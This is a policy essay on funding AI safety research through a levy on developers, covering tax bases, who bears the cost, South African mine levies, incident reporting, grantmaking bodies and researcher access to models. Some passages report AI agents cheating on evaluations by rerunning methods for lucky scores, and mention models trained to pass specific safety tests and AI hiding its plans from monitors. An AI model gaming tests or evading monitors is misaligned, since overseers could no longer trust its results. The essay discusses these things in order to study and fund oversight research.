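Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, told Bloomberg that it is hard to work out what one token is, and that a tax is in trouble if you can't identify its base. His concern is reasonable, because each developer divides text into tokens differently, and the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. A developer could halve its count by using tokens twice as long. Representative Greg Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, that his bill measures revenue as well as tokens to stop companies from gaming the definition.

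Irwin and colleagues expect companies to cheat. A company could bill customers for all their tokens but report fewer to the government, secretly replace an expensive model with a cheap one, or hide the tokens a model uses to work out its answer. Under their proposal, the cloud company that runs the model would check the count. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway uses a similar method to stop oil companies from understating their income. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the system.

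They admit that the first two methods don't work yet, so for now the government would need the last resort every time. Their high rating for auditability therefore seems generous, and they accept that computing may be easier to audit. Some developers also run their models in their own data centres, so the company that owed the tax would be checking the count. A levy on the dollar amount of sales avoids most of these problems, because a company has to hide payments to understate its sales.

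A token tax would miss models that companies run on their own machines. A bank could download a free model and use it heavily without paying any tax. To address this, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. That would be a lot to set up just to collect a $500 million research levy, though a government might want it for other reasons.

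### The objections that Irwin and colleagues answer

Irwin and colleagues answer the objection that a tax would discourage innovation and drive companies abroad by proposing to exempt small firms and phase the tax in only once AI profits had become very large. They give a similar answer to the objection that cheap AI would benefit the whole economy, as cheap steam power did, and that a tax would interfere with this. Waiting for large profits makes sense for a tax meant to replace lost payroll taxes, since the government needs the money only after people lose their jobs. It makes less sense for funding safety research, which has to happen before the models are dangerous.

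The paper also warns that the United States or China could force smaller countries to drop the tax, and suggests that groups of countries adopt it together. It concedes that a token tax would need an expensive bureaucracy, but argues that the cost would be tiny compared with the revenue governments stand to lose. That argument doesn't work for a small research levy, because if the audits cost $50 million a year, they would use up a tenth of the $500 million.

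They would welcome a combination of the two taxes. For a research levy, I would charge a percentage of revenue and use training compute only to help decide which companies owe it.

### Who ends up paying

The company that pays the levy to the government may not bear its cost. It can pass the cost to customers by raising prices, or to shareholders by accepting lower profits. Economists call the share that customers bear the pass-through.

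In a competitive market, pass-through depends on how strongly sellers and buyers react to prices. If a 1 percent price rise leads sellers to expand supply by S percent and buyers to cut their purchases by D percent, customers pay S ÷ (S + D) of a small levy. If S is 3 and D is 1, they pay three-quarters of it. On a $100 bill with a levy of 37 cents, customers pay about 28 cents and sellers pay the other 9.

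If customers can easily switch to a free model or a foreign one that escapes the levy, and D therefore rises to 9, they pay only a quarter of the levy. A developer that tried to charge them more would lose too many of them. This is roughly what happened to American gas pipelines when factories could burn oil instead.

Shareholders also pay more when supply can't change quickly. If a developer's chips are already fully in use and it charges as much as customers will pay for them, it can't recover the levy by raising the price again. In the formula, S is zero. Over several years, the developer might build fewer data centres than it would have otherwise, and customers would then pay through scarcer, more expensive computing. (With only a few large developers, the formula is a rough guide at best.)

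The base also affects who bears the levy. A levy on tokens or revenue adds to the cost of each sale, so developers have an immediate reason to raise prices. A levy on training is a fixed cost. Once a developer has trained a model and paid the $50 million, the price that earns it the most money is the same as it would be without the levy, so shareholders bear most of the charge at first. If developers respond by training fewer models, customers later bear some of it through having less choice.

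Nobody knows how much of an AI levy companies would pass on to their customers. Irwin and colleagues leave the question open, and worry that higher prices could exclude people who can barely afford AI now. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a research group, told Bloomberg that consumers would ultimately pay an AI tax and that it would be regressive, taking a larger share of poor people's income. These effects would matter for a 10 percent tax, but a 0.37 percent levy would cost someone with a $20-a-month subscription less than a dollar a year, even if the company passed on all of it.

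Faivre and Cen note that passing on the cost of a tax can help reduce a harmful activity, because people buy less of it when prices rise. But this works only if the tax makes the harmful product more expensive than the harmless one, and a flat charge on revenue raises the price of both.

### South Africa's charge on dangerous mines

The Productivity Commission wanted each company's payment to rise with the harm it causes. South Africa has tried to do this with its mines. The Department of Minerals and Energy's *Regulations Relating to the Payment of Levies by Mines* (2006) required the Chief Inspector of Mines to determine each mine's health and safety risk and charge a levy based on it. The money went into an account for research on miners' health and safety.

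By 2019 the levy depended on the number of fatal and reportable injuries over three years and the size of the workforce, according to *New Levy Model* (2019), a brochure from the Mine Health and Safety Council, the public body that runs the research. So a mine with more recorded injuries would owe more than a similar mine with fewer. The council still complained that this didn't reward mines with good or improving records, perhaps because injuries stayed in the calculation for three years. It also worried that the research would suffer as accidents fell towards zero.

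The council approved a new formula that made 90 percent of the levy fixed and 10 percent variable, and planned to introduce it by the end of March 2020. A mine could also earn a rebate of up to 10 percent, half for a year without deaths or serious injuries and half for meeting targets on things like dust, noise and heat. On a levy of R1 million, a mine would lose R50,000 for its first serious injury of the year and nothing more for its second. That is a weak incentive to prevent accidents, but it could be enough to make a manager hesitate to report a borderline injury.

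A safety levy doesn't have to raise less money when accidents fall. South Africa's Mine Health and Safety Council bases its invoices on its own budget, according to its *Annual Performance Plan for 2024/25* (2024). Its levy income rose from R86.0 million in 2020/21 to R112.9 million in 2022/23, although the country's mines had 49 deaths in 2022, the fewest since the council began in 1999. National Treasury receipts suggest that the levy raised about R129 million in 2025/26.

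A government could do the same for AI by fixing the total first and using danger only to divide the bill. Suppose two developers with equal revenue share a $500 million bill, and the first counts as three times as dangerous as the second. The first pays $375 million and the second pays $125 million. If the first becomes as safe as the second, each pays $250 million. The research budget stays the same, but the second developer would probably object because its bill has doubled even though it is no more dangerous than before.

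The council's bigger problem was getting the money spent on research. In 2022/23 it spent R3.5 million on research and development, about 3 percent of its levy income, and R14.7 million on legal fees. Its plan lists poor analysis of research needs as a reason it might fail to spend the research budget.

South Africa has a second mine levy, which depends on what a mine produces instead of its own record. The Department of Health's *Occupational Diseases in Mines and Works Act, 1973* (2025), a notice of the rates from August 2025, charges gold mines R3.90 per worker for each risk shift, coal mines R0.62 and iron mines R0.09. Every mine pays another R0.02 for research. Before the research charge, a gold mine with 1,000 workers who each work 250 risk shifts a year owes R975,000, while an iron mine of the same size owes R22,500. A mine can't lower its rate by hiding illnesses or by preventing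 them.

### What would an AI accident record look like?

The closest AI equivalent of the mine levy would charge developers more when their models caused serious incidents, such as breaking into a computer system without permission or helping a user plan an attack. But a levy based on incidents needs enough of them to compare companies. Mines have deaths every year, but the AI disasters that most worry safety researchers haven't happened, so the levy would have to count minor incidents and near misses, which are much easier to hide than a death in a mine.

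A levy charged on reported incidents could discourage reporting, as rewards for low injury rates have done in workplaces. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a survey at a Korean semiconductor company, cites a finding by the US Congress's auditors that such rewards commonly discourage workers from reporting injuries. It also cites studies in which workers left up to 81 percent of injuries and illnesses unreported. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviews 20 studies of the problem in the United States. Research on injured workers may not predict how AI companies would behave, but a company that could save millions by not reporting an incident would have a stronger financial reason to stay quiet than most of these workers do.

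Suppose each reported incident adds $10 million to a developer's levy, and outsiders discover 20 percent of hidden incidents. If a hidden incident also costs the developer $10 million once discovered, hiding one costs $2 million on average, so a developer that cares only about money will hide it. The penalty for hiding would have to exceed $50 million to make reporting cheaper. Even then, the developer could avoid both charges by not looking for incidents. It might keep fewer records of what its models do, or tell its staff not to investigate strange behaviour. That would be worse than having no incident charge, because safety researchers need those records.

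The government could instead charge nothing for incidents that developers report promptly and a lot for those it discovers itself. This would encourage reporting, but each developer's charge would depend more on whether it hid incidents than on how much danger it created. I think that is a reasonable trade, since regulators would learn more from honest reports than from dividing the levy accurately.

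A levy could also be charged on capability thresholds. A developer might pay double for a model that could give a beginner substantial help in making a pathogen. This would charge for danger before anyone gets hurt, without depending on rare events. But an independent tester with full access to the model would have to do the testing, because developers would have a reason to do it badly.

A capability charge could also penalise a developer for an ability that it had made hard to misuse. Faivre and Cen mention credits for companies that meet safety benchmarks, but warn that these add complexity and invite gaming. A credit could reduce the charge if outside testers failed to get past the safeguards. However, a developer might train its model to pass the specific test used, so the testers would have to keep changing the test.

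A cruder version would copy the charge on gold mines and set rates by type of model. Developers might pay a minimum amount for models that anyone can download, even if those models earn nothing, and might pay more for models that act on the internet without supervision than for those that only answer questions. Developers would find it hard to misreport a model's type, because outsiders can usually see it after release. The rates would be unfair to an unusually careful developer, as the gold rate is to an unusually healthy mine.

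## Who should spend an AI levy, and could the field use it?

An independent public body would probably be the best choice to spend the money from an AI levy, with a government AI institute arranging access to unreleased models. That body would struggle to spend $500 million well in its first year, because AI safety has plenty of applicants but too few experienced researchers to supervise them. The law would also have to require developers to give outside researchers access to their models, since a grant can't buy that access.

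### Four possible homes for the money

A government could give the money to a research council, a government AI institute, an independent body that the state and industry fund together, or a body that the developers run. Their strengths differ roughly as follows:

| Home | Technical skill | Independence from developers | Speed | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research council | Broad, but thin on the newest models | High | Slow | None of its own |
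| Government AI institute | High | Fairly high, but ministers can interfere | Moderate | Some, by agreement |
| Independent joint body | Depends on whom it hires | High if developers can't stop paying | Slow at first | None unless the law requires it |
| Developers' body | High | Low | Potentially fast | Best, if developers choose to share |

Research councils are used to keeping funders away from scientists, as UKRI does with the British gambling levy. They could also attract people who have never worked for an AI developer. But councils rely on established academics to judge proposals, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until recently most academics dismissed alignment, the work of making AI act as people intend, as "very fringe". Many students are now entering the field, but universities still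 lack the chips and engineers to train the most capable models.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the government's science and technology department, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 and announced 60 grants about seven months later. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* explains that staff assessed more than 800 applications and helped 101 applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the grants come with computing and mentoring from the institute's scientists, support that few research councils could offer.

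The institute's weakness is that it belongs to a department that also promotes AI use. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, presented alignment research as a way to build the trust that adoption needs. An official there might hesitate to fund a study that could stop a product the minister was promoting. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported OpenAI's statement that its contribution to the Alignment Project wouldn't influence the choice of projects, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it. But the institute needs developers' cooperation to see their unreleased models, so it has a reason not to annoy them.

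The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller, with at most $10 million for 2026. A draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would authorise $100 million a year, but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that House Democrats had signalled strong opposition. Even if the bill passed, a $500 million levy would be five times the centre's budget.

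Developers know the most about their own models, and they do fund some useful outside work. Their AI Safety Fund gave 11 grantees a total of more than $5 million in the round described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming against their users, and the California Institute of Technology received money for a project on detecting disguised biological threats. Neither project seems likely to embarrass a particular company. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* argues that developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. This is true at the moment, but partly because developers decide who else can use the models.

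An independent joint body could copy the Health Effects Institute, except that developers couldn't threaten to stop paying. But somebody would have to build it from nothing, and only a few dozen people in the world make grants in AI safety for a living. The government institute's staff could run the first few calls for proposals while the new body hired its own.

Private donors would still be much faster. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A public body would find awarding grants this way hard to justify, because the companies that pay and the researchers who miss out could both ask why nobody else had a chance to apply. But it could reserve perhaps a tenth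 of its budget for urgent grants and have outsiders review them afterwards.

### How many researchers are there?

A rough count in 2025 found about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022, and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai later searched public profiles and found 373 full-time safety staff, a little over 3 percent of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. xAI didn't respond, and the other three companies said the number was too low but wouldn't give a better one.

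Many people want to join the field. About 1 in 13 applicants to the Alignment Project got a grant. An earlier British programme, which offered up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and public systems from AI risks, funded about 1 in 15 applicants, based on the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*.

Low success rates might mean that good projects are going unfunded, or that many applications are weak. The Alignment Project's shortlist gives some idea of which. If the fund's £27 million covered 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000. Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects at that rate would have cost about £18 million ($25 million). Funding every applicant would have cost close to $500 million, but the institute had already judged most of those proposals not good enough to develop further.

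This probably understates what the field could use, because the grants were capped at £1 million and a larger fund would attract larger proposals. Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million from Coefficient after six weeks of discussion. It had nearly 30 staff within a couple of months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, although some were already in the field and joined through a merger with another research group.

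The main shortage is of experienced people. Training programmes expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, but someone has to supervise them. Suppose 120 of the 600 technical researchers are senior enough to supervise others, and each can take on two newcomers a year. The field could then absorb 240 people a year, however much money it had. Coefficient says its own staff time is the main limit on its giving. Rodriguez, a podcast host, says in *It's still up to us in 2027* that good organisations can't find the right people while serious money is available for good projects. She was urging listeners to change careers, so she had reason to stress the shortage, but funders and employers report much the same thing.

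### What $500 million a year would buy

The number of researchers a fund could support depends mostly on pay and computing. The figures below are assumptions for one researcher for one year:

| | University rates | Well-paid institute | Institute with heavy computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary and benefits | $150,000 | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Support staff and offices | $75,000 | $125,000 | $150,000 |
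| Computing | $25,000 | $125,000 | $500,000 |
| Total | $250,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Researchers for $500 million | 2,000 | about 830 | 500 |

The median American professor of philosophy, political science or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000, depending on the subject, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much, writes Hashim (2026) in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Computer scientists can presumably earn more both at universities and at Anthropic. In *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution promises pay well above academic and nonprofit levels but doesn't try to match the shares that developers give their staff.

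At the middle rate, the fund would need more technical researchers than the whole field had in 2025. If the field keeps doubling every three years, it will take nearly four years to add 830 people, and some of them will join developers. A government could start at $100 million a year and raise that by $100 million annually, which would also keep the levy rate low at first. It could copy the terms of Resolution's grant too, which guarantee $108 million and provide the other $52 million only if Resolution hires successfully and needs the computing.

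A levy might mainly raise salaries if it funds researchers who already work in the field. Paying 100 of them 20 percent more to leave their current charities, for example, would produce little extra research for the public. Donors may soon compete for the same people. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Much of this may go to other causes, but even a small part could rival a levy. The fund would add more research if it spent its early money on training research managers and recruiting experienced scientists from other fields.

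Computing costs vary even more than salaries. Training a small model for half an hour on one advanced chip costs a dollar or two, so a student can run hundreds of these experiments. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A fund could pay for many experiments on small models that anyone can download, but it couldn't train a frontier model of its own.

### Making developers share their models

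Researchers outside the companies therefore need developers to give them access to models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is the best guide to what they need. It covers outsiders who test models for dangerous abilities, but researchers on grants would need much the same things.

With black-box access, a researcher can ask the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers used to produce an answer, such as the probability the model assigned to each word. White-box access covers the whole system, including its activations (the numbers that pass through the network while it runs), and lets the researcher train the model further. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still be able to explain how to make one, so a black-box test of the public version can miss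 the danger. A researcher who can use a version without refusals, or retrain the model, is more likely to find it.

Testers also need to know how the developer trained the model, and they need enough time. The British institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Europe's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

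A levy law could be more exact and require every developer above a certain size to give researchers approved by the fund a stated level of access, for at least 20 working days before release and for several years afterwards. Governments can already influence who sees a model early. Hashim reports that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6, and that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve customers one by one. Officials could have approved some researchers too.

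Access might also stop some outside experts from leaving for AI companies. Hashim suggests that it may attract them even more than the pay does, and several well-known economists and philosophers have recently joined them. It would be hard to match developers' salaries with levy money, but a law could give outsiders some of the access that employees have.

The law could also require developers to provide computing. If a developer with a million chips set aside 0.1 percent of them, researchers would get 1,000 chips all year, worth about $17.5 million at $2 an hour. The law should set the amount in chip-hours rather than dollars, because a developer could otherwise provide fewer hours by putting a high price on each one. Cash is usually better, though, because researchers can rent chips elsewhere without showing a developer what they are studying, and the fund can shop around for a lower price.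 Computing from the developer makes most sense for experiments on a model that can't leave its machines.

### Keeping secrets safe

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving outside testers more access. Charnock and colleagues explain that a tester with grey-box access can sometimes work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it outputs. Someone with a version that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack. Testers who work for several companies may accidentally carry ideas between them. Supervising testers also takes time from staff who may be busy preparing a release.

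Most of these problems have ordinary solutions. Researchers can work through an interface that returns activations without letting them copy the model. Developers can give them temporary accounts, limit each account to what the project needs, and log everything they do. Researchers can read the most sensitive documents in a guarded room after a background check, as auditors do in other industries. One person at each company can deal with the researchers so that other staff can get on with their work.

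Newer tools are meant to let outsiders analyse a model without seeing its secrets, but they still handle very large calculations poorly, and some require everyone involved to be online at once. Copying an unreleased model to a government laboratory would give thieves a second place to steal it from, so it would usually be safer to leave the model with the developer and have the government institute check that researchers get the access they are owed.

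Access could also increase in stages. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes open access to limited systems, registration for stronger ones, and access to frontier systems only for vetted organisations and purposes. A fund could start a new team on models that anyone can download, then give the team extra access to a released model. The team would work on an unreleased model only after showing that it could follow the rules.

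Confidentiality agreements need the most care. They can reasonably protect a model's design, but letting the developer approve the paper would repeat the problem the tobacco companies created. The government institute could settle disputes over what to remove, with a deadline so that a company couldn't delay an awkward result until people lost interest.

### Research on models that nobody uses any more

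Italy's drug trials typically took six years to publish their results. If AI research took that long, developers would have replaced the models it studied several times before the results came out.

Some research loses value faster than other research. A list of questions that trick one model into helping with a weapon may be useless after the next update, so it is worth funding only if researchers can finish it in weeks. Work on incentives should last longer. The Alignment Project is paying the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues to study what rules should surround AI systems and what the systems should remember or forget. It also supports Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who are testing a training method with more predictable results. The method could matter for years, but only if developers adopt it.

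The fund should be most reluctant to pay for slow research that applies to only one model. It should be more willing to pay for training people, who can move on to the next model as Finland's nuclear experts can to the next reactor problem. The law could also make developers keep retired models available to researchers. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders need this access to repeat an experiment. They could also use it to check whether a finding about an old model still holds for its successor.

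AI might shorten the delay by doing some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in smaller models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, wrote training programs, tested the results and shared what they learned. Each attempt trained a model for about half an hour on one chip.

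Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. If a model behaves well in 60 percent of tests and training raises this to 80 percent, the method has closed half the gap. The agents had to improve the model's results on several tests at once, because the overall score was zero if any one result failed to improve. On all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Methods the researchers chose using that test also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

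The agents also beat 28 experienced human researchers on the seven faults for which the humans had proposed fixes, but the comparison favored the agents. Each human had up to eight hours to suggest one idea and no chance to improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The difference in cost is more striking. Five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, plus the chips for training and testing. Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, so one person working for eight hours costs $1,200.

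In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65 percent in an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic employs two of the paper's authors and sells these models, so independent researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

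The study's main limit is that all ten faults were already known and easy to test for. A fault that appears only after an agent has worked for several days takes much longer to study, and nobody can train a model against a fault they haven't noticed. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements last through a lot of further training for other tasks. They warn that safety may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Monitors also caught 39 cases of cheating by the agents in 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agents reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance.

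Faster experiments would remove only part of the delay between applying for a grant and publishing results. Suppose a project needs 7 months to win a grant, 12 to hire people and design the work, 12 for experiments and 5 to publish. If AI cuts the experiment time by 90 percent, the total falls from 36 months to about 25. To save more time, a fund would have to decide on grants faster and let researchers publish early results. People would also need time to read those results. If an AI-run search costs about $1,000, $500 million would pay for half a million of them, far more than a field with 600 technical researchers could check.

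### What the fund shouldn't pay for

Some safety research, such as training chatbots on people's ratings, also makes models more capable. If a levy funds too much research of this kind, developers may build dangerous models sooner.

People who worry about AI disagree about how strictly to exclude safety research that also makes AI more useful. Supporters of a strict rule argue that safety researchers are trying to gain time, and anything that speeds up AI uses some of it. Opponents argue that a model which follows instructions reliably is bound to be more useful, so a ban on useful work would exclude much of alignment. Developers are also more likely to adopt a safety method that doesn't make their model worse. Chen and colleagues accounted for this by rejecting any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

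Their rule didn't exclude methods that raised those scores, but a fund could add that check. Suppose one method closes 30 percent of the safety gap and raises a model's general test scores by 1 percent, while another closes 5 percent of the gap and raises the scores by 10 percent. The fund should pay for the first and leave the second to developers. The same comparison would help the fund tell whether a model had become safer or had just got better at tests in general.

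This wouldn't work for theory, or for any project that hasn't produced results yet. Reviewers would have to judge whether a developer with no interest in safety would pay for the work anyway. Such a developer would probably pay for cheaper training or better reasoning, but probably not for a study of whether monitors can catch an AI that is hiding its plans. The Alignment Project scored applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, none of which directly addresses that question.

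Automated research is a hard case even with such a test. Chen and colleagues released the code for their system, and someone could presumably use much of it on tests of programming or mathematics instead of honesty. A fund might reasonably pay researchers to run the system on safety problems but not to improve its general research ability, since developers already have strong reasons to do that.
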